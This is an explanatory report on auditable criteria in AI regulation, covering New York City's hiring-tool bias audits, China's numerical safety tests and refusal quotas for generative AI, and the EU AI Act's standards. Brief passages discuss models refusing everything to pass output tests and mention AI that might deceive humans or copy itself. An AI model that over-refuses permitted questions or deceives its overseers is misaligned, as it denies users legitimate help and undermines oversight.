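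### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job applicant might, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione et al., 2024). The study randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

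The researchers found audits from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent by email.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are required to, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

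An auditable criterion has to define what is being audited, and New York City's definition depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Those decisions are internal to the company, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's account of them. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An investigator could probably check whether a system does this from its product manual.

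### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 employers and vendors and 11 auditors. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

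The two research teams reported different rates of low ratios largely because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found that only nine of 386 were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one ratio that low in 53% of them. An audit with 23 ratios has 23 chances to include a low one. The later sample was also larger. It shows that many employers publish unflattering results, but not that publication is unbiased. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and Wright and colleagues know of an employer that took down a report with two low ratios.

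Even the formula could be read in more than one way. Because the highest rate is the denominator, a ratio above 1 should be impossible, yet 54% of the audits contained one. Auditors generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, if a group below the 2% limit has the highest rate, the rules don't make clear whether its rate is still the denominator. A worked example in the rules would have easily solved this.

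Missing data is a harder problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group, first treating them all as rejected and then as selected. Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example had not stated their race. If all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, B's selection rate would be 96 out of 450, or 21%, and its ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.71. If the tool selected them all, B's rate would be 32%, higher than A's.

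If all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80. The researchers concede that this is unlikely. When they instead spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that employers publish to two or three decimal places.

### What auditors said about the work

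Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. One of their main difficulties was getting data, because vendors usually hold it and the law puts duties only on employers. Auditors have to persuade vendors to share the data, and vendors can refuse, sometimes by citing a non-disclosure agreement.

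Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. The rules forbid auditors to infer these, but interviewees said some did so anyway, often from people's names. One client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half female.

Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing data. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee said their own firm would never do this, but readers of the published summary have little means of checking.

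Interviewees also disagreed about independence. Some thought auditors could advise clients on reducing bias, while others thought giving such advice disqualified them, as it often does in financial auditing. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same employer, which seems hard to reconcile with the rule that the auditor can't work for the employer.

### The Comptroller rechecks the city's work

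In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and concluded that it was ineffective. The state's auditors had interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints and repeated one of the department's own reviews.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that complaints did not get through, since 75% of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call got through, an applicant who receives no notice may never learn that a tool was involved.

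The repeated review is the most interesting part. The department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and identified one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits.)

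The two public bodies reached very different findings about the same 32 companies. Vague rules may explain part of the gap, especially on independence. But careless reviewing probably explains a good part too, because the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Even the higher count may understate how common noncompliance is among employers in general, because researchers had found these companies through their published audits, and neither review covered companies that had published nothing.

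The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the state's auditors had found.

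In 2026 the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement of the department's laws in general. The 2023 rules appear to be unchanged. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees, which could lead to changes later.

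Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but dropped its central requirement. Employers there will have to tell people about these tools from October 2027 but won't need a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims.

### Other employers' data, invented data and job performance

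An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a vendor pools two employers. At the first, 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women move forward, so the ratio is 1.00. At the second, 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women move forward, so the ratio is 0.50. The pooled rates are 48% for men and 45% for women, so the second employer can publish a ratio of 0.93.

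This is a serious flaw, because employers use the same tool with different cut-offs and for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They found apparently identical results in the reports of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue, though lawful pooling might explain this. Pooling is still useful for a company that hires 30 people a year, which has too little data for meaningful ratios, because pooled figures at least show how the tool behaves elsewhere. The department could have required each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones.

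Employers can also use test data, meaning any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool, when they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rules don't define. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, less often than pooling. One auditor's test data was worthless because it used a random number function to generate applicants' scores, and random scores will be roughly equal across groups whatever the real tool does.

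A good impact ratio doesn't make a good tool. A lottery would give every group an expected ratio of 1.00, but the employer would learn nothing about who can do the job. A tool that predicts performance well might have a ratio of 0.75, and whether its use is justified would depend partly on that accuracy. The federal guidelines call for an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to provide evidence that it is valid for the job. New York copied the calculation but not the call for evidence. News coverage nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their software was free from bias, and some vendors have made similarly broad claims about their audits.

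### The case for a narrow measure

The best argument for the ratio is that auditors could calculate it immediately. Had the council required hiring tools to be "fair", auditors would have had to choose between incompatible definitions, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Auditing job performance would have taken much longer, because an employer learns how well people perform only months after hiring them and never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

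A computable measure also lets outsiders catch mistakes. The tables that reported selection rates also listed the number of applicants and the number selected, so Gerchick and colleagues could see that some of the rates did not match those counts. They could calculate the effect of missing data for a similar reason. An auditor's general opinion that a tool was fair would be much harder to check.

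One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly, but that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Other auditors said the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems and discuss them across departments. Wright and colleagues strongly criticize the law's design, but they also credit it with making employers measure results and ask whether they need these tools.

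This defence is fairly convincing for the ratio itself. Most of the failures came from the rules around it, which let employers decide whether they were covered, use other companies' data and post results where few people would find them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register, version numbers for tools, ranges that reflect missing data, and measurements at the cut-offs employers use. The measure could still be computed with these changes, but finding out whether a tool picks good employees would take a separate study of the people it helped to hire.

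## China: numerical pass marks for generative AI services

China sets pass marks for generative AI services, whereas New York City makes employers publish a ratio but sets no threshold for it. A company normally has to show that it meets China's pass marks before it offers a service to the public. For example, at least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to disclosing someone's trade secrets.

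### Filing a service

The legal basis is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other central government bodies in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment from services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which seems to include most public chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an unofficial translation, the official aims in Article 1 are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations.

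TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) added the numerical requirements. This technical document, TC260-003, from China's national cybersecurity standards committee set the criteria for the Article 17 assessment, according to SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, kept most of these requirements and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a provider that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

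Researchers and companies had a large part in writing the standard. The 41 drafting organisations include eight universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They also include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which must pass the tests themselves.

*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers make two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service with its provincial office. A company that only calls an already filed model through a software connection registers with the local office instead. The lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch as soon as they have connected such a model.

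The CAC's list had 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. By 31 October 2026, it had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Services must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

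### The tests, from training data to refusals

The 2025 standard contains these numerical checks. A "mode" is a type of content, such as text, images, audio or video.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | None given | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, judged by people | 4,000 items per mode | 96% acceptable |
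| Filtered training data, judged by software | 10% of the data per mode | 98% acceptable |
| Model outputs, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model outputs, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit and the 90% mark for outputs appear in the standard's main requirements. The other figures and the list of 31 risks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The list was a binding part of TC260-003.

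A source of training data can be a website, a supplier or an open dataset. The provider samples each source before and after collecting data from it, and can't train on it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The standard gives no sample size for this check, so a provider could look at 20 pages and accept the source if at most one was bad. A source with 10% bad content would pass that test about 39% of the time. The later check of 4,000 filtered items is much stricter, but it still allows 160 bad ones.

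For the output test, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every mode and language of the service. Seventeen of the risks concern discrimination or what the standard calls violations of "socialist core values", and each needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, including breaches of privacy and copyright and seriously inaccurate medical information, need at least 20 each. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the topics of the other 870. The provider should update the bank at least once a month.

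The assessor then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and counts the outputs that contain none of the 31 risks. This count uses the model's raw output, before any filtering in the finished product. Users would therefore probably see bad answers far less often than the 10% the standard allows, especially since most don't ask about terrorism or state secrets.

No single risk has its own minimum score. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail every question on three such risks, answer everything else acceptably and still score about 92.5%. The overall result for the benefits agency's sorting system hid its errors on handwritten forms in the same way.

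A model that refused every question would probably pass the output test, since a refusal contains none of the risks. The two refusal tests deal with this. The first uses at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second uses at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A provider that blocks all of these subjects will fail the second test, but one that blocks only Chinese history could pass, because as few as 20 of the 500 questions (4%) can be about history.

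### Who does the testing

TC260-003 lets a provider assess itself or hire a third party. The assessor records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" for every provision and attaches supporting evidence, and the provider submits the report when it files. If the provider assessed itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of checking legality must all sign the report. One person may sign in two of these roles. The 2025 standard has no equivalent reporting rules.

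A provider that misses a pass mark may explain that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe how it plans to comply later. The report's overall conclusion is then that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify what the regulator should do with it.

The regulator seems to run its own tests, though neither document describes them. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models. Someone at one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't very clear, and passed the second time.

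After launch, the provider must continuously monitor inputs for attacks, regularly evaluate the model, fix the safety problems it finds and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It must also repeat its own safety assessment after "important" updates, a term the standard doesn't define. The question bank must be updated monthly, but the provider doesn't have to run the new questions, and a passing result has no expiry date. A service whose model never changes could apparently rely on its original score for years, even if its users start asking different things.

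### How often a bad service passes

Suppose a service must give at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to pass, and its true rate is 89%. The number of acceptable answers in a random sample will average 890, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of about 10. The pass mark is about one standard deviation above the average, so the service will pass about 17% of the time.

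If the service fails, the provider can try again. The chance of failing five independent attempts is 0.83⁵, or about 40%, so the service passes at least once about 60% of the time even if the model does not improve. The last column of this table shows the result if the assessor instead pools the five samples and requires 4,500 acceptable answers out of 5,000.

| True rate | Passes one test | Passes at least one of five | Passes on the combined sample |
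|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% | 1% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% | 51% |
| 91% | 88% | Over 99% | 99% |

Neither TC260-003 nor the 2025 standard limits the number of attempts or requires providers to report failed ones. Someone who reads a score of 90.3% in a filing can't tell whether it was the only result or the best of ten. Because 1,000 questions is a minimum, a provider could also keep adding more and stop when the score reaches 90%.

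The simplest remedy is to make providers log every attempt and to judge them on the combined sample. As the table shows, this also helps a service at 91%, which would otherwise fail its only test about 12% of the time. But combining the samples would be unfair to a provider that had fixed its model between attempts, because the old answers came from the earlier version. The count could restart for a new version if the provider documents what it changed and the assessor uses new questions, though some providers would presumably make trivial changes just to restart the count.

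Another option is to set a higher pass mark for the sample. If the assessor required about 916 acceptable answers, a service at exactly 90% would pass less than 5% of the time, and a service at 89% would have only about a 2% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. But a service at 91%, which meets the requirement, would pass only about 27% of the time unless the provider paid for a larger sample.

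These figures assume that every attempt is independent, which may be too pessimistic. If the bank has 2,000 questions and the model always answers each one the same way, two samples of 1,000 will overlap a lot. A service that gets 89% of the bank right would then have a 9% chance of passing one attempt and a 37% chance of passing at least one of five. The test judged by software should also catch some weak services, if the software is as strict as the human judges.

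### What the numbers settle

A provider, a hired laboratory and a provincial official who have the same 1,000 marked answers will agree on whether the service reached 90%. New York's auditors, by contrast, could not always agree on the denominator of a ratio. With fixed numbers, a small company also knows what to prepare before it files, and officials can process hundreds of filings a year without debating what "safe" means each time. European legislators chose to leave such numbers out of the AI Act.

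At a conference in January 2026, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that regulators will only dare to regulate AI once they know how to measure and supervise its safety (Ma, 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*). He also argued that the safety boundaries of generative AI are inherently uncertain. If so, it would be risky to infer much from a 90% score beyond how a service answered one set of questions.

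### Judging the answers

The provider writes the rules for judging whether each answer is acceptable. The standard calls for operating procedures and a basis for judging all 31 risks, but it doesn't require two people to mark each answer, and it sets no minimum level of agreement between markers. Two honest markers might well disagree about whether an answer "harms the national image" or spreads "false and harmful information".

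Small differences in marking strictness greatly affect the chance of passing for a service near the pass mark. Suppose a service's true rate of acceptable answers is 89% and its markers overlook one in ten unacceptable answers. The measured rate will average 90.1%, and the chance of passing a single test rises from 17% to about 57%. Four extra attempts with accurate marking would raise the chance of passing at least once only slightly more.

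The provider also writes the questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model during training, and doesn't require the provider to keep that bank separate from the one for the final assessment. A model could learn acceptable answers to the 2,000 questions and still do badly when a user words one differently, so it is doubtful that the score measures what it is meant to measure. In NIST's face recognition tests, by contrast, developers never see the photographs. The CAC could get some of the same benefit by keeping a secret question bank and publishing how each service scores on it.

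### Political content

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, translated both documents. In its introduction to TC260-003, CSET describes some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data, as widely recognised internationally, and others as specific to China's tightly censored internet. The first listed risk is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Zou and Zhang, scholars in Sydney and Beijing, likewise say the interim measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

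A model has to answer at least 95% of the test questions about subjects like China's political system and history, and its answers to other questions must avoid the listed political risks. Together, these requirements give a provider a reason to train the model to give approved answers on these subjects, since a model that constantly refused would fail. A risk of auditable criteria in general is that a precise pass mark can enforce censorship as efficiently as it enforces privacy.

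TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to some dangers that worry AI safety researchers: AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass marks for these risks, and the 2025 standard doesn't mention them.

In *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, the Chinese researchers Li, Qi and Fang also propose going beyond a fixed list, with assessments that adapt to evolving risks and differ by setting. Their framework looks at how faithful a system's outputs are, how widely people use and trust it, and how well the authorities can govern it. They try it on AI that assists doctors, where one risk that a bank of test questions can't detect is the technology spreading informally through a hospital.

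### Rules and inspections in 2026

GB/T 45654-2025 appears unchanged, but China has added related rules. An amended Cybersecurity Law with a new article on AI took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025), it is meant to support research as well as reduce risks. China also has new measures on services that imitate human interaction, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) includes in its overview of Chinese AI rules. The CAC's latest list includes one such service and three that run on phones.

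TC260's working group on AI safety met in July 2026 and discussed more specialised safety standards for applications in several industries. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that standards for six fields would soon go out for public comment. China and several other countries have also drafted an international standard for responding to the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026) calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

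There is little public evidence on how well the tests work. The CAC's notices give the number of services that complete filing, but not their scores or the number of rejected applications. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the more stringent requirements are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The most informative official account so far comes from the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, which had police forces around the country inspect filed and registered services in 2026. According to National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), most operators concentrated on reducing wrong outputs and lacked verifiable control over what their models produced and how data moved and was used. The bureau published no figures, so it's hard to know how serious the failures were.

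The bureau stressed that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. A company that builds on a filed model must still complete its own registration and safety assessment. The bureau said the most common false signs of compliance were security equipment that companies had bought but never used and rules they had announced but never followed. If a company can't prove that it followed a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of mismanagement.

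That criticism also applies to parts of the standard. For many of the checks without numbers, the assessor confirms that a document includes a procedure. For monitoring, the assessor looks for written systems, plans and some logs or records, but doesn't have to test whether the monitoring catches an attack. The bureau now wants companies to keep records that let an inspector trace where data came from and what they used it for.

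## European Union: turning legal duties into standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, with nothing like China's 90% pass mark. Private standards bodies write the technical details at the European Commission's request. By late October 2026, they had completed only one of the standards that providers need, and the EU had postponed the duties by a year or more, partly because the others were late.

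### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring staff, grading exams, scoring credit or deciding who receives public benefits. The benefits agency's sorting system would probably not count, because the Act's preamble gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the agency bought a second tool to recommend whether each applicant is eligible, that tool would be high-risk.

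Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also obliges the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name, to run a quality management system. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, with short "essential requirements" in the law and the technical details in standards. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It works roughly like this:

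1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, drafts the standard. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend without a vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
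5. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

After that, the authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the law, but only for the duties that the standard addresses. An authority can still find that a system breaks the law, but the provider starts from a much stronger position than one that has to explain its own method.

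### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Others need a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has approved for this work.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometric ones, such as hiring or benefits tools | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face identification or emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied cited standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
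| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often a notified body |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to review the evidence first. A hiring tool that requires an independent audit in New York City therefore doesn't require one in the EU, although its provider must document far more.

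A notified body reviews the same material, but it can also demand the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, ask for access to the trained model. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public regulator assesses it instead of a notified body.

The missing standards may reduce independent checking when they arrive. A provider of face identification software can't choose self-assessment until there are cited standards on accuracy and the other requirements, or Commission specifications in their place. The same applies to some manufacturers of regulated products under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act.

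The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, put their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This should save the companies money but may leave assessors with less evidence. Another change puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of outside assessments for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office will delegate the work to notified bodies.

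### Working through "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to keep an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout its lifetime, and other parts of the Act make this partly checkable. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand, and keep signed and dated test reports. But the Act doesn't name a metric, a threshold or a minimum number of test cases.

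The choice of metric matters greatly for the eligibility tool. Suppose the agency is comparing two products, and 9,000 of 10,000 applicants are entitled to a benefit.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people refused | 300 | 50 |
| Unentitled people approved | 300 | 550 |
| Total errors | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |

Both providers can truthfully declare an accuracy of 94%, but Tool A wrongly refuses six times as many people. A tool that approved everybody would score 90%.

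A standard could deal with this through a clause like the following one, which is invented for illustration:

> The provider shall declare the share of entitled applicants that the system refuses and the share of unentitled applicants that it approves, both overall and for each group the system is meant to serve. Before testing, the provider shall set a maximum for each share and record its reasons, including the error rates of the process the system replaces. The provider shall test the system on at least 5,000 real cases not used in development, and keep the cases, the outputs, the version number and a signed and dated report.

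Two auditors with the provider's files would almost always agree on whether it had done these things. They could rerun the test on the stored cases, compare the declared figures with the report, and use the dates to check whether the provider set its maximum before seeing the result.

They might well disagree about whether the maximum is appropriate. The provider of Tool A could allow 3.5% wrong refusals because the agency's own staff wrongly refuse 4%, and its tool would pass with 3.3%. The provider of Tool B could set a limit of 1% because a refused family may be unable to pay its rent, and its tool would pass with about 0.6%. Both providers would have recorded a reason for their limit. Choosing Tool B would mean 250 fewer wrong refusals and 250 more wrong payments, and testing cannot show whether that trade-off is right.

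JTC 21 could narrow the choice by requiring a tool to do at least as well as the process it replaces. But an office that performs badly could then buy a tool that performs just as badly. A single minimum score for all tools would be even harder to defend, because Article 15 applies to exam grading and border checks as well as benefits.

The Commission reviews standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, parts of which come close to defining an auditable criterion. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible, so that compliance can be verified objectively. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025. According to the Commission, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A clause that lets each provider pick its own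 threshold would arguably fail too, unless the reviewers accept a recorded reason as making the choice non-arbitrary.

### Fundamental rights

The Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, which writers of product standards have little experience with. A toy standard can specify how hard a tester should pull on a teddy bear's eye, but there is no accepted measure of whether an AI tool used to administer benefits respects human dignity or the right to good administration. The European Commission (2025) conceded, in written answers to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, that including fundamental rights in product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards.

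Discrimination is probably the easiest part to measure, and JTC 21 is drafting a standard on managing bias. But an impact ratio like New York's wouldn't be enough to establish whether a system discriminates unlawfully in Europe, because courts there decide case by case whether an organisation has a good enough justification for a difference between groups.

The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), mostly relies on procedure. It lists four ways in which a provider can verify how well it controls risks to rights:

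- consult people whom the system may affect, or groups that speak for them
- test the controls in real conditions
- have independent experts from several fields review them
- consult the public bodies that enforce these rights

These are options, and the draft's annex on consultation is "informative", so a provider could ignore it and still conform to the standard.

An auditor could use the minutes to confirm that the eligibility tool's provider met a claimants' group in March, and to see what the group objected to and what the provider then changed. Auditors would find it much harder to agree on whether the provider took the objections seriously enough, or whether the tool now respects people's rights.

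Standards can set stricter criteria for small parts of a right. For example, a standard could require the agency to give every refused applicant written reasons and, on request, a new decision by a member of staff within 20 working days. An auditor can count the cases in which the agency fails to do this. But a clerk who spends ten seconds on each case and always agrees with the tool would satisfy this requirement, so the auditor would also want to know how often staff overturn the tool's recommendations.

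### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires a provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how its system performs in use, to find out whether the system still complies. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an auditor can check whether a plan exists and whether the provider follows it.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can design monitoring that fits their organisations. Unless a standard sets a minimum, one provider could measure wrong refusals every month while another reads its complaints once a year, and an auditor would have no agreed basis for faulting the second.

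The provider also depends on data from the organisations that use its system. If tribunals overturn half the refusals that the eligibility tool recommended, the agency will know, but the provider may not. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. A useful contract would specify which figures the agency sends and how often.

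Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the regulator in the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also final deadlines, which run from when it learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
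| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the search for causes. This rule helps auditors, because a quick repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Reports on systems that the AI Office supervises go to that office, which forwards the relevant information to a national regulator.

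Auditors can easily check whether a provider met the deadlines, but it is harder to check whether an event counts as a serious incident. The definition includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Tool A's 300 wrong refusals could be treated as 300 serious incidents or as part of the error rate that the provider declared in advance, and the provider would presumably argue for the latter. If 200 of the 300 people had the same nationality, a regulator would be much more likely to see the refusals as evidence of discrimination, but the provider would notice the pattern only if it had broken down the errors by nationality.

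### One cited standard, and new dates

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only completed standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal in October, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

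EN 18286 covers Article 17 but not Article 15. A provider can use it to show that it has proper procedures for testing, documentation, monitoring and reporting incidents, but it has no cited standard to rely on for how accurate a system should be or how to measure its accuracy. The 2025 draft defines quality objectives as measurable goals that the provider sets. An auditor can check whether the provider met those goals, but would learn fairly little about the system if the goals were modest.

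Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that the drafts in July 2026 still included standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists all the other requested standards as still in development. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose AI models. It points providers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't give them a presumption of compliance.

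CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, perhaps partly because they started early. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act, and later had to replace the request. The review in February 2025 then found problems with how the drafts fitted together, what each should cover and how detailed they were. Large committees also take time to reach consensus, especially on rights that nobody knows how to measure.

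In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the usual formal vote after its public enquiry. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

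EU legislators then postponed the dates through the Omnibus, which they adopted on 8 July 2026. They cited delays in producing the standards and other guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems, such as hiring and benefits tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

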